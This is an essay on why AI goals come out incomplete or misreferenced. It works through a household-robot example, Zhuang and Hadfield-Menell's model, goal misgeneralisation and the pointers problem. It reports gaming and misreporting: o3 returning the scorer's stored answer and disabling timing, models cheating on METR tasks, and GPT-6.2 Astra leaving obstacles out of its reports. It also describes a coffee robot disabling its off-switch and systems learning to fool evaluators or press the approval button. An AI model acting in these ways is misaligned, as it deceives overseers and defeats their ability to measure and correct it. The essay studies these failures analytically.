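| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.69 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.41 |

If the robot starts at the top of the table, its work first raises the value to 2 at the even split, which is the best the father can get. But the robot's score keeps rising after that, so it continues until there is no dinner, and he ends up worse off than before he spoke. Most of the loss comes at the end. The value falls by 0.07 in the first half hour past the even split and by 0.28 in the last six minutes.

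Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. This follows because, if b were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by taking a little from b to increase a, so the process would not have settled.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. Dinner can't get less than zero hours, so the father still has 1.41. The person can end up arbitrarily badly off only if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Suppose a and b are now levels of safety and comfort that still add up to 2 but can go below zero, and the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). The even split gives −0.74. Maximising safety alone gives about −148 if comfort can fall to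 −5, and about −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

These are strong assumptions. The score has to rise whenever a counted attribute does, so the robot's job is never done. That fits a goal like "as high as possible", but "on the shelf at 200 cm" is fully met once the bottle is on the shelf. Everything the person cares about also has to compete for the same resources, but in a real kitchen, moving a bottle uses up little else that the person cares about.

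The person in the basic model also never changes the score, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting him do so can rescue him. At each check, he should tell the robot about the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, U is the person's utility, and C measures resource use. The ratio is roughly how much he gains from putting a bit more into that attribute now. At the top of the table it is 1.12 for safety and 0.37 for dinner, so he should mention safety. The two ratios are equal at one hour each, which is when he should tell the robot to stop. He then gets the full value of 2 without stating a complete goal.

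This works only if the robot changes things slowly enough between checks, wastes no resources, and doesn't interfere with the next correction. If it can waste resources, it might ruin dinner for a tiny gain in safety, and then the only policy guaranteed to do no harm is to switch it off at once. Another remedy is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. But someone would have to tell it which attributes those are, and there are a great many that nobody has listed. In the model, the harm comes from setting an incomplete score once and leaving it to a strong optimiser, which is close to what Wiener had said about the factory.

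### Can context fill the gaps?

Instructions leave out some things that matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that reward functions do too, and that careless design is not the only cause. Contracts between people are incomplete because covering every case would be impossible or too expensive. In AI, known techniques cannot implement some of the rewards that designers would like to use. Designers should therefore plan for a permanent difference between the reward and what people want.

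The dispute is about whether a capable system would fill the gaps in an incomplete goal. Two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated this online. Russell described a toy decision problem in which a machine gets its only reward from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch the machine off, and it has a button that disables the person. The machine's best policy is to press the button, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun replied that this mattered only if people clever enough to build such machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

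*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay on that debate, argues that the example combines two different machines. One is a sort of wheeled cup-holder that can only fetch coffee, and nobody is afraid of it. The other can carry out requests it has never seen before. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, whether to bring it dry, whether freezing it to avoid spills is acceptable, and whether downloading a picture of a cup would count. The essay argues that if a machine gets all of these right from general principles, we need an explanation for why it would then conclude that a dead bystander is fine.

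This is a good argument about instructions. The second machine can use common sense to complete an order for coffee, but not to complete the objective that its common sense serves. As a commenter under *Fetch The Coffee!* pointed out, that objective is something like "satisfy requests" rather than coffee, and somebody had to define it. A machine that maximised a poor definition might fetch coffee impeccably while breeding creatures in the basement that constantly make easy requests.

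Current agents don't always fill the gaps in their instructions either, as their results showed when AM-Bench left out constraints. Common sense can't fill every gap anyway, since a bottle may show no sign that it belongs to the neighbour.

### How hard does the system optimise?

Even with an incomplete goal, the results may be fine if the system doesn't optimise very hard. The Outcome Pump's own rules can be used to check this. The chance of each future is proportional to how likely it was anyway, multiplied by the chance that the device accepts it. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and there was a one in a million chance of an explosion that would throw her further:

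| How much more readily the device accepts the explosion | Odds of rescue to explosion |
|---|---|
| Equally | 100,000 : 1 |
| 1,000 times | 100 : 1 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 : 10 |

A device that accepted any future with the mother outside the building would almost always produce a rescue, since rescues are much more common than explosions. It would sometimes produce the fall from the window. The explosion becomes likely only when the user rewards extra distance heavily enough to outweigh the rarity of explosions. Yudkowsky's result therefore depends on the strength of the optimisation as well as on the badly chosen wish.

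Real scores can behave like the one in the dinner example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to drift away from the goal once somebody optimises it. It cites Gao and colleagues (2022), who optimised language models against a learned score and checked the results with a separate model that stood in for true quality. Quality rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. Stopping in time would have avoided the fall, but in ordinary use nobody has the true score they would need to know when to stop.

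Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* proposes a system whose tasks need only bounded effort and resources, and which can question the user before and during the work. According to the page, questioning helps only if the system recognises an ambiguous situation as ambiguous. A modest target isn't enough without a bound on effort. A robot that maximises the *probability* that the bleach is on the shelf can never be completely sure it is there, so it could install a camera, then a second in case the first fails, and then lock the kitchen door. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", one of Wiener's examples, also has a modest target, since it has only a modest amount of water to carry.

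In the models, strong optimisers push omitted things to extremes, but it is an open question whether builders have to create such optimisers. They have an obvious motive to do so, since a system that optimises harder finishes more jobs, but most users would still be happy with a robot that puts the bottle up and goes back to the washing-up.

### Knowing what was meant and wanting to do it

The premise that the system pursues the stated goal rather than the intended one has drawn the most criticism. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, found the standard examples close to self-contradictory. In them, a machine able to outwit the human race also thinks it can maximise human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip while they beg it to stop. He argued that a machine that confused would misunderstand much else and would never have become dangerous. Steven Pinker made a similar point in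 *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he treated the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence.

Charlie Steiner explored a more constructive version. A developer would train one system to model the world and understand language, so that it connects sentences with real situations, and would then give it commands in ordinary English. The better the system got at modelling people, the better it would understand the commands. This resembles the "do what I mean" proposals and shares a flaw with them. If the system maximises its own estimate of how well an outcome fits what the speaker wants, it may look for outcomes where that estimate is mistakenly high.

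Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where Yudkowsky works, answered Loosemore in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligent machine would certainly understand what its makers had meant, but would treat this as one more fact about the world to use in pursuing whatever goal it already had. A MIRI research agenda, quoted in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, gives the example of contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway.

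Bensinger also argued that programmers have to write the machine's goal before the machine is clever enough to understand them, so they can't ask the finished superintelligence what to write. If they write "become friendly when you are clever enough", they must also specify what counts as friendly, and any mistake stays in the machine as it improves. He accepted that a machine that cared about its makers' intentions would be safe, but he thought getting it to care was the whole problem.

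Bensinger is right that understanding doesn't imply motivation. A burglar may understand that the householder wants to keep her television. We also have reason to expect a machine's knowledge to improve by itself, but not its goals. A machine with false beliefs about shelves will drop bottles and can learn from this, but when a machine achieves a bad goal, the result gives it no similar evidence that the goal was wrong.

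However, this only shows that a system *can* understand what people mean without acting on it. It doesn't show that this will happen when developers have trained the system to act on what it understands. The early argument assumed a particular design. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explicitly sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day and considers a future AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. In that design, the programmers write the goal before the system understands what they mean. Developers of language models instead begin with a model that has learned from a vast amount of text what people mean by "helpful", and then reward it for answers that fit. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach this level of language ability so early. That weakens the timing argument, although the developers still had to choose a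 reward, and it goes to answers that *look* helpful.

### What the early argument had claimed

Matthew Barnett thought that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic when they saw GPT-4, and the resulting exchange went on for more than a year. He never claimed that they had expected machines to misunderstand people. Barnett distinguished three things:

- The system understands human values.
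- People can get from the system a usable judgement about which outcomes are good.
- The system cares about those values.

He agreed that MIRI had always considered it difficult to make an AI care, but never to make it understand. He claimed that MIRI had also considered it difficult to get a usable judgement from an AI, and that GPT-4 had made this look much easier. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. It also generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked for.

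Some good quotations support Barnett. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the flood in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares treated choosing the objective and making the system pursue it as separate tasks, and worried about both.

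Yudkowsky responded in May 2024 with a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that the essay isn't literally about an AI, and that its point is how much has to get inside a superintelligence for it to want the right things, rather than what it could predict or understand. In the discussion that followed, he added that even a perfect function for judging outcomes wouldn't be enough, because somebody has to physically connect that function to the machine. If a person presses a button to express approval, the machine may discover that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett replied that this was a different problem from the one he was writing about. He also expected supervisors to stay in control, since checking work is usually easier than doing it.

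Each of them seems right about a different text. The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English, so the essay can't be a prediction that AI will misunderstand English. It shows that a wish described in terms of bodies and distances leaves out most of what matters, which is still true. But MIRI's later writings used the same difficulty as a reason to expect trouble in specifying an AI's objective. Barnett seems right about those, because nobody now has to describe "rescue my mother" by her distance from the centre of a building.

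Another participant objected that researchers had always expected weak systems to do as they were told. In Bostrom's example, the participant noted, the AI pleases its sponsor until it learns that it can do so more reliably by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, and the chatbots of 2023 hardly acted on their own. Barnett answered that those models gave no sign of obeying as part of a long-term plan. He predicted that models would become considerably more agentic over the next few years and stay about as easy to correct.

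Good behaviour in weak systems can't count for much either way if both sides predicted it. This argument was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is less convincing for the agents of 2026, which work through long tasks with real tools and can do real damage.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported several cases involving recent models. In one, METR had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a piece of code. The scoring program had already calculated the right answer, and o3 found that answer in the program's memory and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so that its solution seemed extremely fast. When METR asked afterwards whether the user had intended this, o3 answered no all ten times.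 It cheated far more often on tasks where it could see the scoring code.

Loosemore's argument doesn't account for this, because o3 could tell that nobody wanted the result and had produced it anyway. But o3 gave its answers afterwards, so they show that it could make the judgement when asked, but don't show whether it made a similar judgement while working. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra is better evidence on that point, because in simulations the model sometimes judged an action out of scope *before* taking it.

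By June 2026, models cheated often enough to interfere with measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. For example, a model might make ten attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 57% if METR discards the attempts in which it cheated. The task is therefore within the model's horizon unless cheating counts as failure.

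There is also evidence that models mostly do what people intend. The agents in AM-Bench almost always kept to limits they had been told about, and in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was less prone to destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. One would expect neither result if models took every instruction literally and pursued it to the extreme.

These findings concern two kinds of incomplete goal. AM-Bench's deleted constraints and UnderSpecBench's unclear targets both involve missing words that the user could have supplied.

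The o3 case is mainly about training incentives. The user's request was clear enough for the model to identify what it had violated, so "and don't tamper with the timer" would have added no useful information. Developers often train models on tasks that a program scores automatically. If the program fails to detect a trick, training rewards it as it would an honest solution, and the model may learn to look for more tricks. METR observed only the behaviour, so this account of its origin is an inference, but it explains why a model would do something that it can also condemn. The cause is less certain for GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1, though rewards for finishing tasks may have contributed.

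A scoring program is also a stated goal, and it omits things its author cares about, such as leaving the timer alone. So the four premises fit o3 fairly well if the "stated goal" is the score used in training rather than the user's sentence. In the early examples, the omission is in the wish, and a capable listener can usually repair it. An omission in the score is harder to repair because the score shapes what the listener tries to do. It is also not obvious how training could make a model care about fast code rather than a high mark for speed, which is a form of the pointers problem.

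In this evidence, the models took shortcuts on particular tasks, and people found out. None of it looks like an omitted attribute going to its minimum. After finding a shortcut, developers can correct the scoring program and train again, which is roughly the repeated revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But developers can do this only for the shortcuts they catch, and GPT-6.2 Astra's habit of leaving known obstacles out of its reports would make some harder to catch.

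## Fixing what a learned goal refers to

Even if a designer wrote down everything the father cares about in his kitchen, a robot that learns from examples wouldn't act directly on that description. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the robot scores well, and the designer has to hope that the robot has learned the described goal. If the examples fit several goals equally well, the scores can't show which one it has learned.

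### Three goals that fit every training kitchen

Imagine that a company trains a robot in 500 kitchens and rewards it whenever it puts the bleach on the top shelf. By coincidence, the top shelf in every one of these kitchens is also the only white shelf and the one farthest from the door. The robot then goes to work for the toddler's grandmother, in whose kitchen these are three different shelves:

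| What the robot has learned to look for | Score in the 500 kitchens | Where the bleach goes at the grandmother's |
|---|---|---|
| The top shelf | 100% | Pine shelf, 190 cm |
| The white shelf | 100% | White shelf, 60 cm |
| The shelf farthest from the door | 100% | Metal rack, 120 cm |

If the robot has learned to look for white, it puts the bleach within the toddler's reach, even though the instruction was clear and the company always rewarded the right thing.

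Another 5,000 kitchens of the same kind wouldn't help. A kitchen with a brown top shelf might, because a robot that identifies the shelf by colour would lose its reward there, but such kitchens may be rare. If one kitchen in 1,000 has a top shelf that isn't white, a set of 500 has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing none. Even if the set contains one, a robot that identifies the shelf by colour is right in the other 499, so training does little to change it.

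Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Training is ambiguous between the intended score U and another score U′ if, for every training condition σ:

the best policies for U under σ = the best policies for U′ under σ

They prove that if a training method could produce any of the systems that do as well as possible in training, and U′ differs badly enough from U outside training, the method may produce a system that pursues U′ there. This shows only that such an outcome is possible. Real training methods favour some goals over others that fit equally well, and a designer who knew that a network learns height more easily than colour could be fairly confident about the grandmother's kitchen. But a perfect training record alone doesn't justify that confidence.

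### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, from 2022, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent got its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the designers had specified the goal correctly, but the agent had learned to go to the end of the level instead.

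In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, a game-playing agent that falls into the first pit is just bad at the game. To tell the two failures apart, researchers can also score the agent on the suspected wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this in small game worlds with cheese, keys and chests. Nearly all the trained agents did well on levels where the intended and wrong goals called for the same behaviour. On levels where the goals called for different behaviour, agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the wrong one.

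The remedy in that work is to train more on levels with high *regret*:

regret = best possible score − score the agent got

A robot that goes by colour has no regret in 499 of the 500 kitchens and the largest possible regret in the one with the brown top shelf. The average loss is only 0.2%, so ordinary training does little to correct it. A method that searches for the worst case would keep training the robot in that kitchen until it got the task right. This approach reduced misgeneralisation in the game worlds, but it works only if the training set contains such a kitchen or the designer can generate one.

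Language models also pick up traits their developers didn't intend. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), developers can suppress a trait in later use by asking for it during training. For the robot, this would mean telling it to prefer white shelves while it trains, then leaving out that instruction afterwards. This plausibly works because the instruction already produces the trait, so training does less to make it permanent. But developers have to notice an unwanted trait before they can ask for it, and nobody had noticed the colour in the 500 kitchens.

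### Rabbits, emeralds and sums

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar puzzle. A linguist is studying a language that is completely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". To test the translation "rabbit", she asks "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and he agrees. When she asks about an owl, he disagrees. But his answers would also fit "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since both are present whenever a rabbit is.

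The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is right, rather than a fact the linguist lacks the evidence to find. His conclusion follows only if observable behaviour is all there is to meaning, as he believed. Someone who thinks that causes and learning history also determine what a word is about can accept the puzzle and reject the conclusion.

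*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist's position with that of a vision system that learns "cat" and "dog" from labelled pictures. The comparison is fair, but Quine's own alternatives are mostly harmless in a robot. Any bottle that stands on a shelf also stands on an undetached part of a shelf, so the robot would act the same way under either reading. "Top" and "white" can pick out different shelves, and anyone can see when they do. Quine's alternatives could matter if a designer asked for as many gavagais as possible. A machine that counted rabbits would score ten rabbits that each live for a year above one that lives for ten years, while a machine that counted year-long stages would score them equally.

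Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle is closer to the robot's situation. All the emeralds anyone has examined are green. They also fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, which is the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Goodman called this property "grue". Choosing the simpler hypothesis doesn't solve the puzzle, because which one is simpler to state depends on the language. If a language's basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green afterwards), "all emeralds are grue" is short, but saying that they are all green requires saying that they are grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

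Evidence and a preference for simplicity can't settle what a learned goal refers to without a language in which to measure simplicity. People seem to have such a language built in. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the view that green things strike us as alike because noticing them was useful to our ancestors. For a network, design and earlier training instead determine which features are easy to learn, and those features serve as Goodman's basic words. Nobody seriously expects a robot to change shelves on New Year's Day 2030, but a camera system may learn "white" more easily than "highest above the floor".

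Kripke's puzzle, which he drew from Wittgenstein, is about what makes an answer correct. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define "quus" as follows:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

A woman is asked for 68 plus 57 and says 125. A sceptic asks what fact about her past shows that by "plus" she meant addition rather than quus, a function that matches addition on every sum she has done so far but gives 5 for this one. She could say that she is disposed to add, but the sceptic will ask how she knows that she isn't disposed to compute quus. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, the correctness of an answer depends on a community in which people correct each other. *Asymmetric Communication*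 (2026) takes this to mean that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule.

In one test, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Of its 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

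This is good evidence that a right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. But it has little bearing on Kripke's puzzle, which would also apply to a model that never made a mistake. Most people would make a mistake somewhere in a 35-digit sum too, and nobody would conclude that they were following a different rule. These models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

Kripke's answer still gives a reason to call putting the bleach on the white shelf a mistake, since the grandmother or any other English speaker would correct it. Barman and colleagues note that a benchmark gives a model only a fixed record of such judgements. A household robot is better placed because the family can keep correcting it, but they can do so only after it has put the bleach at 60 cm.

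### Pointing at the shelf and getting the finger

The company could add kitchens with brown top shelves until neither colour nor distance from the door fits the rewards. One rival goal would remain, because it fits the rewards no matter how varied the kitchens are.

Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* asks only how to communicate a request like "give me a strawberry" so that plastic ones don't count. It sets aside side effects, the rest of human values, and philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why showing the system examples may not be enough. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. They want to teach the system about strawberries, but the labels come from the button, and the strawberry is only one step in the chain of causes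 behind each press.

In the kitchen, suppose the mother watches the training on a screen and presses a button when the bottle is on the top shelf:

bottle on the top shelf → picture on the screen → mother's judgement → button

A concept later in this chain can fit the labels better, because it also predicts the mother's mistakes. Say she labels 1,000 placements, and in 30 of them she mistakes the flat top of a cabinet for a shelf. "The bottle is on the top shelf" then predicts 970 labels correctly, while "the mother will think it's on the top shelf" predicts all 1,000. A robot that has learned the second concept could later satisfy it by covering the camera with a photograph of the bottle on a shelf. If it has learned "the button goes down", it could press the button itself.

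Friedl and colleagues prove something similar for systems that answer questions. If the person grading the answers makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal under all possible changes of conditions ends up giving the answers the grader would believe. No real system reaches that limit. If the grader is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a system that gives the answers the grader would believe is possible but not guaranteed. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

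An experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some evidence of this in language models. Feedback on answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of them correct. The report classifies this as goal misspecification, but it would also fit Arbital's account. Which label is better depends on whether one sees the evaluators' approval as the goal the developers set or as their way of indicating the goal.

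One remedy Arbital suggests is *conservatism*, in which the system sticks to plans that closely resemble the ones people approved. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, it goes back there for the same brand. This works rather well against the three-goal problem, since a conservative robot would look for a shelf that was top, white and farthest from the door. It would find no such shelf in the grandmother's kitchen and so have a reason to stop, but it would also stop in most other kitchens.

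In *ambiguity identification*, the system notices that several concepts fit and asks which one people meant. The robot could ask the grandmother, "The highest one or the white one?" The system has to put the alternatives into words, because trying them out gives misleading answers. If it tapes up the photograph and waits to see whether the mother presses the button, she will press it, which will seem to confirm that fooling her was the goal.

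A designer might instead forbid the robot to learn any concept that involves the mother or the button. Arbital raises the concern that a clever enough system would evade this rule by learning a very complicated property of the bottle's surroundings that amounts to a model of what would fool her. It does not present the problem as hopeless, and suggests capping how complicated the shelf concept may become once the system has learned it well enough. A robot that knows nothing about people can only learn about shelves, so the difficulty might not appear until it starts to understand the mother and can learn the concept that involves her.

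### When the goal is about something that isn't there

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same things. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the hardest part of the problem starts where that assumption fails. His essay *The Pointers Problem* models a person as someone who chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for the things in the person's own model of the world and u measures how much she values them. Most of these are *latent variables*, things that she infers but doesn't directly observe. The grandmother never observes the toddler's safety, for example. She sees a child playing on the floor and infers the rest. She also wants him to *be* safe, which is different from wanting to believe it.

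That difference causes trouble if a system learns from her judgements. Suppose the robot asks her to rank pictures of how the kitchen would look under various plans. She ranks a picture last if she sees bleach near the floor, but ranks some highly because the bleach is behind the cereal and she doesn't notice it. The robot may conclude that she wants the bleach hidden. *The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example, in which a system learns that people prefer mass killings that stay out of the news.

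The robot can aim at what is true in the kitchen and ignore the grandmother's impressions when the goal concerns bleach, but Wentworth asks what this would mean for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose she wants a bowl of milk on the top shelf to keep the house spirit content. The robot can put the milk there, but if a cat drinks it, whether the robot has failed depends, in her model, on the spirit's mood. If the robot reasons with her model, it will predict badly, and if it uses a more accurate one, "the spirit is content" doesn't refer to anything.

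*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A modern listener who doesn't believe in souls could still give a helpful answer by working out what he cares about, perhaps whether animals can suffer. Commenters objected that the idea of suffering is hardly clearer than that of a soul, and that people today may be just as confused in ways they can't detect.

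Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a general method for matching one model to another. He argued that people already have experience of learning that something they valued doesn't exist, and have views about what to do then, so a system should learn how they would want such cases handled. This seems right for the spirit, since the grandmother could say whether the milk is a family custom she would keep up regardless. But the problem remains, because the system would also have to locate "what she would endorse on reflection" in her model.

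Most tasks don't involve spirits or other things that may not exist, and Wentworth himself thinks that at least some concepts match something real. A machine with a very different model of the world could still recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree tells it something about the next.

### Do some concepts stand out?

If shelves and trees stand out for any learner, an agent might learn to pick them out in training without much help. David Lewis developed a philosophical version of this idea in the 1980s. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. When several interpretations fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural candidate. This view, often called *reference magnetism*, would explain why "green" means green and not grue.

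Naturalness helps less with the shelves. "Top", "white" and "farthest from the door" are all fairly natural, unlike "grue". If naturalness means closeness to the properties of physics, "something pushes the button down" may even be more natural than "the bottle is on the top shelf", since shelves are a human invention. Lewis's theory is also about what words refer to, and it doesn't predict which property a network will learn to pursue.

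Learning depends on the teacher and learner finding the same candidate meanings plausible. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that a learner can acquire words even with infinitely many possible meanings, provided it can rank them by plausibility. Quine recognized that his linguist relied on something similar when she assumed that the native was enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. The grandmother can assume that a babysitter is enough like her, but it is an open question whether she can assume this about a neural network.

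Some alignment researchers expect that she can, because they think that different learners converge on the same concepts. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of it for two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Take a bent coin that somebody tosses 10,000 times in the morning and 10,000 times in the afternoon. The coin's bias meets two conditions:

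- Once you know the bias, the morning's results tell you nothing more about the afternoon's.
- You can work out the bias, near enough, from either batch alone.

If one reasoner's concept meets such conditions, and a second reasoner's concepts also explain why the two batches are alike, then the first reasoner's concept must translate into something the second reasoner has. The result still holds approximately if the conditions hold only approximately.

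The theorem gives some reason to hope that a machine will have a concept of a shelf. But two photographs of a kitchen from different angles would each show both which shelf is highest and which is white. Both concepts would probably translate, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the robot has made its goal. The theorem also assumes that the two reasoners already predict the same things. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a case where that may not hold. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself without human examples, developed concepts that human experts didn't recognise.

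Language models might seem to avoid this problem because they learn from human writing. A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argued that a model's concepts don't need to match ours as long as it knows what we mean when we refer to something, and that predicting human text trains it to know this. Such a model also knows what people believe about souls and vampires, so it could understand the altruist's question. The commenter conceded that a stray piece of text in the prompt can disrupt the process.

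Tests of how well models' concepts match ours have given mixed results. *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (2025) found that models could sort items from psychology questionnaires into the categories psychologists use, and that GPT-4 did this best. Several other studies have people and models rate many words, calculate how far apart each pair of words is, and check whether the same pairs are far apart for both. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used this method and found that GPT-4 and three other models came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did. Larger models did better overall, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation, and the gains were uneven across the ten dimensions of meaning tested.

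The results are worse for abstract concepts, whose properties 21 models listed in *The Grounding Gap* (2026). The models the study describes in detail gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. The correlation with people's answers was about 0.33 for the best models and about 0.91 for other people. Larger models weren't reliably better.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and four models rated 240 sentences for traits such as sarcasm. The ratings agreed well, but the underlying patterns of similarity between sentences differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. These differences changed little across three Gemma models of increasing size. So a model can judge a sentence much as a person would but relate it to other sentences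 differently.

These studies mostly infer a model's concepts from its answers, and the ones that found large gaps tested abstract or figurative language. They give little reason to think that a model's concept of a shelf is strange. They give more reason to worry about words like "safe" and "careful", which the father relies on when he leaves the details to the robot. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) examined the internals of image-recognition networks and found coherent representations of familiar concepts, but not of unfamiliar or altered ones. A network that represents "top shelf" well in 500 similar kitchens might therefore represent it less well in the grandmother's kitchen.

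One clear advantage of language over labelled examples is that a single sentence can rule out a wrong goal. "Put it on the highest shelf, whatever colour it is" rules out "the white shelf" as the goal, without an example from a kitchen where the highest shelf is brown. But developers train a model to act on sentences partly through people's ratings, and those ratings don't settle whether it learns to follow the instruction or to do what a rater will accept.
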